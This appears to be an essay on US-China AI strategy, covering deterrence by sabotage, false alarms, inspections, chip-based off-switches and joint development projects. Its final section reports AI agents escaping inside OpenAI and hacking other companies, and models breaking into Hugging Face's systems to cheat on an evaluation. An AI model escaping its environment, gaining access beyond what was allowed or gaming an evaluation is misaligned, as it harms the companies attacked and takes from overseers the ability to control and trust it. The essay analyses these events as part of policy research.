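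The United States and China do not face equal obstacles. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, several of them with more than one site, and more laboratories in Europe. That is a lot for China to watch, but their security was poor, and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish more of their models, which gives outsiders some information, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, and the law obliges them to help the state. If this is right, American intelligence is more likely than Chinese intelligence to be working from guesses. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may not exist until after they are needed.

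Spying to check on a project also looks the same as spying to copy it. During the Cold War, the two sides tolerated some espionage for the sake of stability, but a few botched missions still nearly caused a crisis. With AI, the information that would reassure a government about its rival's progress could also help that government catch up. Each side therefore has reason to keep the other out, and perhaps to spread false reports that its own work is going badly so that it can avoid sabotage. Those false reports would make true reports of slow progress less believable.

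### Why most alarms could be false

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real recursions are rare. In a hypothetical case, agencies investigate 200 suspicious projects, of which 10 are real recursions. If they flag 90% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the other 190, they raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false.

A leader who knew only that the agency was "90% accurate" would badly misjudge the odds. For only one alarm in ten to be false, with everything else unchanged, the agency would have to flag only about one harmless project in 200 instead of one in ten. If the government waited for a second, independent source of the same quality to agree, only about one alarm in five would be false. But both sources would flag only 81% of the real recursions, so the government would miss about one in five and lose time waiting. The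 sources also might not be independent, since two agencies looking at the same large delivery of chips could easily make the same mistake.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of suspicious projects are real. If half were real, nine alarms in ten would be correct. This partly helps the case for MAIM, because a recursion becomes more likely as AI improves, which makes any given alarm more believable. But once every leading developer has automated most of its research, real and harmless projects will look more alike, so harmless ones should be wrongly flagged more often.

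### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND researchers who criticised the paper in 2025, thought these uncertainties would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and since nobody could identify the critical moment, either might act on a misreading. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, also sees the long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main source of danger. In her paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she concludes that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. A shorter period of doubt would leave fewer chances for a mistake but also less time to correct one, which would be especially risky if Abecassis is right about how late the red line comes.

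As with premature attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM. Even without a deterrence regime, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM would bring some order to the impulse to attack during the years before states can reach a verifiable agreement.

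The reply is convincing if governments already expect a rival's superintelligence to ruin them, but less convincing if Mazarr is right that neither Washington nor Beijing yet thinks this way. In that case, a public doctrine of sabotage would add to their fears by giving each government's planners a reason to look for signs of a recursion and to worry about what the other side's planners were finding.

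"Superintelligence Strategy" includes measures to make mistakes less likely and less harmful. States would tell each other which activities they consider intolerable, and would learn to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Building data centres in remote areas would limit the damage from a strike prompted by a false alarm. However, it would not make false alarms less likely, and leaders might be more willing to order a strike on weak evidence if they expected fewer casualties.

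Signalling matters, but a rival can notice a signal and still misread it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. This was one exercise about crises in general. Still, both sides have had decades to learn what troop and ship movements mean, while sabotage of an AI project has no established meaning yet.

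### Planning without a threshold

If nobody can say at what point a state must act, a government could try to manage without a fixed threshold. Mazarr proposed this in early 2026 under the name "Resilient Equilibrium". Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually, so the proposal is to prepare for a growing series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or a system that causes harm by itself. Few would come from a rival great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would not fix any of them.

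The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against threats that both fear, such as bioterrorism. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and about systems going out of control. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort, though, would go into resilience. This would require dispersing and protecting AI sites, and the rest of society would need better computer security, protected infrastructure, and practice at keeping essential services going when something fails.

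The great advantage of this approach is that a false alarm does little harm. A government that wrongly believes its rival has begun a recursion spends more on defence and intelligence than it needed to. Under MAIM, the same mistake could lead to sabotage or a missile strike. This difference matters a lot when false alarms are as common as they are in the example above.

Mazarr's plan includes no way to stop a dangerous project. If an AI began to improve itself recursively, as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a hardened and dispersed project would be harder to stop, even for a government that had lost control of its own project and wanted help. Mazarr concedes that promises alone can't settle much when the United States and China trust each other so little. The plan's measures also conflict once both countries adopt them. The United States is supposed to learn as much as possible about Chinese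 AI while concealing its own, and if China does the same, both will know less than they do now.

The "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published with RAND in April 2026 depends less on a forecast. It is meant to avert disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary, so that a rival with a lead in AI would be less tempted into aggression. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so they do not need to find a red line. But because the strategy avoids restricting the pace of AI, it can prepare for a recursion but cannot prevent one, and it leaves the makers of a project largely responsible for stopping it from escaping their control.

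## Could states agree on joint development before a crisis?

Deterrence and resilience both leave each country to build its own AI. If superintelligence is as dangerous as "Superintelligence Strategy" argues, an obvious alternative is for rivals to build it together, or at least under each other's supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this eventually, but give few reasons why it couldn't happen sooner.

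### The argument against early agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues make most of their case on this question while rejecting a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would halt AI development immediately or once tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking. They assume that no authority stands above states, so each relies on its own strength for security. Armed forces want the very abilities a moratorium would halt. Without a way to check, each government would also fear that its rival was continuing in secret, and so would continue too. The authors therefore expect a treaty without verification to be "toothless", and think states will break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

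This is a good argument against a treaty that nobody checks or enforces. But the paper's next chapter proposes inspections, and MAIM relies on threats of force. A treaty against recursions could use both. It would then be much like the paper's own regime, but formally agreed, so the main question is whether inspections would work. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called the latest research on this early but promising.

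Self-interested states can still agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted missile defences, but they agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build very few, because each wanted to limit the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues use this treaty as a model for an understanding not to fortify data centres.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on a promise. In a trust dilemma, each would rather stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears being left behind. Good inspections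 can be enough to secure restraint in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for racing.

The dangers described in the paper suggest a trust dilemma, in which each side would stop racing if it trusted the other to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full throttle, and nobody gains by winning a race that ends that way. But they also recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that leaders would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Such leaders would keep racing even if they knew that the other side had stopped.

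### A project that includes the rival

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an international AGI project in a single sentence. They call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that governments fund together, compare it to the Baruch Plan, and list it as a variant of the bid for monopoly. They move on to an American Manhattan Project for AI because the international version has attracted less interest from policymakers.

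The objections "Superintelligence Strategy" raises to an American AGI project mostly don't apply to a joint project that includes China. Satellites would still spot the compound, but China would already know where it was. China would have little reason to bomb its own researchers, or to fear that the United States alone would dictate terms after the project succeeded.

Some objections to a national project also apply to a joint one. Countries outside the project, such as Russia, might see a US-Chinese effort much as China would see an American one. The member hosting the data centre could throw the others out and keep the computers. A joint project could also lose control of its AI, as a national one could. These would have been better reasons to reject a consortium than its lack of support.

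Lack of support is an odd reason to reject a consortium, given why the paper came out when it did. In an interview that Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks said that AI might soon become much more prominent, and that people asking what to do would then have "at least something lying around". A detailed plan for a consortium would be just as useful then.

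The paper's conclusion makes the dispute look more like one about timing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a slow recursion under multilateral supervision once AI has made countries richer and their relations have relaxed, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. They don't specify whether several states would run it together or one would run it while the others watched. They don't want a permanent standoff, and either arrangement would be closer to a CERN for AI than to one.

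The low tolerance for risk would be hard to write into an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate that risk. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, argues that nobody can do the same for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases to calculate the odds from. The estimates in the news that September, which ranged from 10% to 25% for the best-known names, expressed only personal confidence. States that supervised a recursion together would need some other way to agree that the next step was safe enough.

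### The case for building it together

The most ambitious design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else, leave narrower AI alone, and share the benefits. Without competitors, the consortium could take as long as safety required. The proposal leaves open how to persuade states to accept the ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

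Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, made a smaller proposal in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. The United States and China would set up a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control equally and split the profits equally through taxes. Both countries would receive the best models at the same time, so neither would have to fear a sudden leap by the other or be tempted to start a war to prevent one.

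Goldstein and Salib argue that the more evenly matched the competitors in a race are, the more sense it makes to call it off. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who begins half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, might as well run, but two runners who begin level would do better to cancel the race.

How close the race has to be for a state to prefer an agreement depends on how much the state fears losing. Suppose winning is worth 100, an agreement is worth 0, and losing is worth −400. At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150, and it becomes worthwhile only when the chance of winning passes 80%. But if losing is worth only −100, the state would race at anything better than even odds, so a small lead would be enough to prevent an agreement. The United States, which has more chips, may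 well believe it has such a lead.

Goldstein and Salib also consider whether each step ahead might be worth more than the last. An AI 5% better than a rival's might bring in an extra 5% of the world's output, while one 10% better might bring in 20%. They answer that this gives a clear leader a reason to race harder, but doesn't give one to two states that are level, because the first steps are worth least and the other side can match them. This seems right, and it also means that a deal becomes less likely once one side pulls away, so states have a reason to negotiate before anyone starts a recursion.

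The joint laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, or each country would suspect the other of racing in secret. If everybody knew it was the best in the world, the two sides would only need to watch for very large projects elsewhere, which are conspicuous. But Hendrycks and colleagues want a supervised recursion to go slowly, and it is hard to stay ahead while going slowly. Either the joint laboratory races the national ones, or its members hold the national ones back, as MAGIC would. Holding them back requires something like a moratorium for everybody else, so the paper's objections to a moratorium would apply to that option too.

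Another design puts more weight on commercial benefits. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested modelling an AGI project on Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its partners began building a satellite network in the 1960s. Intelsat worked, but the Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War. If China stayed out of an AGI project in the same way, it would still have its reasons for sabotage.

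### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states won't rush to set up verification without a strong cause, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. A government that wants to keep its data centres can let inspectors in to show that the sites are harmless. The paper's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory to check for hidden missile deployments. Over time, states would rely less on spying and sabotage and more on verification and joint off-switches, which let several governments stop a project together.

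Inspectors, like spies, could copy what they were sent to check, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI instead. It would examine a data centre's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. Human inspectors would find it harder to limit what they reveal, since they can't forget what they have seen. The authors admit that the idea is speculative. It would also require each side to trust the AI inspector, which the other side could have secretly made loyal to itself.

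"Superintelligence Strategy" mentions joint off-switches without describing one, but some of the chip features it proposes to prevent smuggling could serve as one. A chip could need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, or run existing models but block the training of new ones without permission. If two governments each had to sign, either could stop a project by withholding its signature. This would be much safer than a missile and easy to reverse after a false alarm, but it would also let each government shut down part of the other's economy during a trade dispute. If stopping a project instead required both governments to agree, the one running it could refuse.

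In the MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that threatening sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI. Such threats seem to have no precedent, and states have reason to resist blackmail. Anything they disclosed under pressure would also need very careful checking.

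The charge is unfair because states already have some evidence on which to base their first threats. They spy on each other and can see large data centres from space. A government could use that evidence to demand access to one suspicious site, then use what it learned there to make a more precise demand. How well this works depends on how good the initial spying is, so the United States would be at a disadvantage if Arnold is right about Chinese laboratories.

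### When cheating pays

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose a state gains 100 by secretly breaking an agreement if it isn't caught and loses 50 if it is. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × 100 − p × 50, which is positive only when p is below two in three. With a penalty of 300, the expected gain is positive only when p is below one in four. With no penalty, the state can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain.

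Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a treaty needs a penalty, but the penalty doesn't have to be force. A member of a joint project that cheats can lose its share of the models and the profits. A joint project also reduces the gain from cheating, because a secret project is worth only what it achieves beyond the joint one. But researchers would bring home knowledge from the joint laboratory that would make a secret project easier.

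Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the penalty. If they thought a secret recursion would probably escape their control, the gain from cheating might be 20 instead of 100. Even with a penalty of only 50, cheating would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded two in seven, or about 29%. An alarming accident could therefore make agreement easier by lowering the detection rate that inspections need to achieve, without improving the inspections themselves.

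### Does agreement need a crisis?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't make cooperation conditional on a crisis, either in their case against a moratorium or in their conclusion, which places cooperation after growth and détente. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in an interview that states would forestall superintelligence unless its development came with clear benefit sharing or "something more multilateral", and that this would be "much later on". Hendrycks expected more decision makers to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", people who think very powerful AI could arrive within the decade. A big advance in AI agents might persuade them without a disaster. Wang's call for a rethink in November 2026 was addressed to the industry and doesn't settle when states should cooperate.

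*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is also hopeful. It suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, as it was for the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The ozone layer is a weak precedent, because a country that gave up ozone-damaging chemicals did not risk being dominated by one that kept using them. Nuclear proliferation is a closer precedent, although the great powers kept their own nuclear weapons.

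Nuclear history doesn't settle whether states need a shock before they cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. But in 1959 they had both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases from the continent, without any comparable scare. A shock isn't always enough, either, since the Baruch Plan failed even though it came less than a year after Hiroshima.

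Waiting for a crisis is also risky. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance to control a recursion, so the crisis would have to be frightening enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* instead proposes starting early with achievable milestones and strengthening them over time.

Gunitsky adds a reason for making arrangements beforehand. Nuclear deterrence works because each country can destroy the other's cities, but an AI that has escaped control has no territory or population to threaten. MAIM aims to deter states, so this doesn't refute it. But once an AI has escaped, threatening its makers achieves little, and governments would have to contain it with whatever channels and off-switches they had already agreed on.

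Gunitsky draws on the late political scientist Nathan Sears, who used "survival interdependence" to mean that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognise it. Sears thought that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposed "existential security" as a separate aim. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, explains that this aim treats humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the interdependence but treat it as a national security problem, which leads them to rely on threats. Sears's approach describes the danger better than it describes how governments behave, and a government that fully accepted it would still be unsure whether its rival did.

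### What happened in 2026

Several alarming incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, though they fell well short of catastrophe. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. They write that OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and that in August it emerged that things had been worse than the company first implied. Gunitsky describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

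On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks this largely set off the month's wave of warnings. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation between laboratories and between countries. The same month, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

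On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

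Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

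The alarm came before the diplomacy but didn't necessarily cause it. The letter appeared at about the same time as OpenAI's disclosure, so many employees may have signed it for other reasons. Some of the diplomacy also continued earlier work. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024, well before these incidents, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this commits a state to stop a recursion, admit inspectors, accept an off-switch or share a laboratory. The letter doesn't bind governments. The incident channel is the most useful step for preventing mistaken attacks, since a government could use it to explain an accident before its rival assumed the worst, but it depends on that government choosing to call. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, judges that the summer's events were not enough to persuade the federal government to act,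 and recommends lobbying it for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

A worse incident might not make states more willing to cooperate. Gunitsky mentions two Chinese reactions from mid-September. The internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. That danger threatens both countries, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, which is a reason to prepare for sabotage. A larger accident could strengthen either view, depending partly on whose AI caused it and who was harmed.
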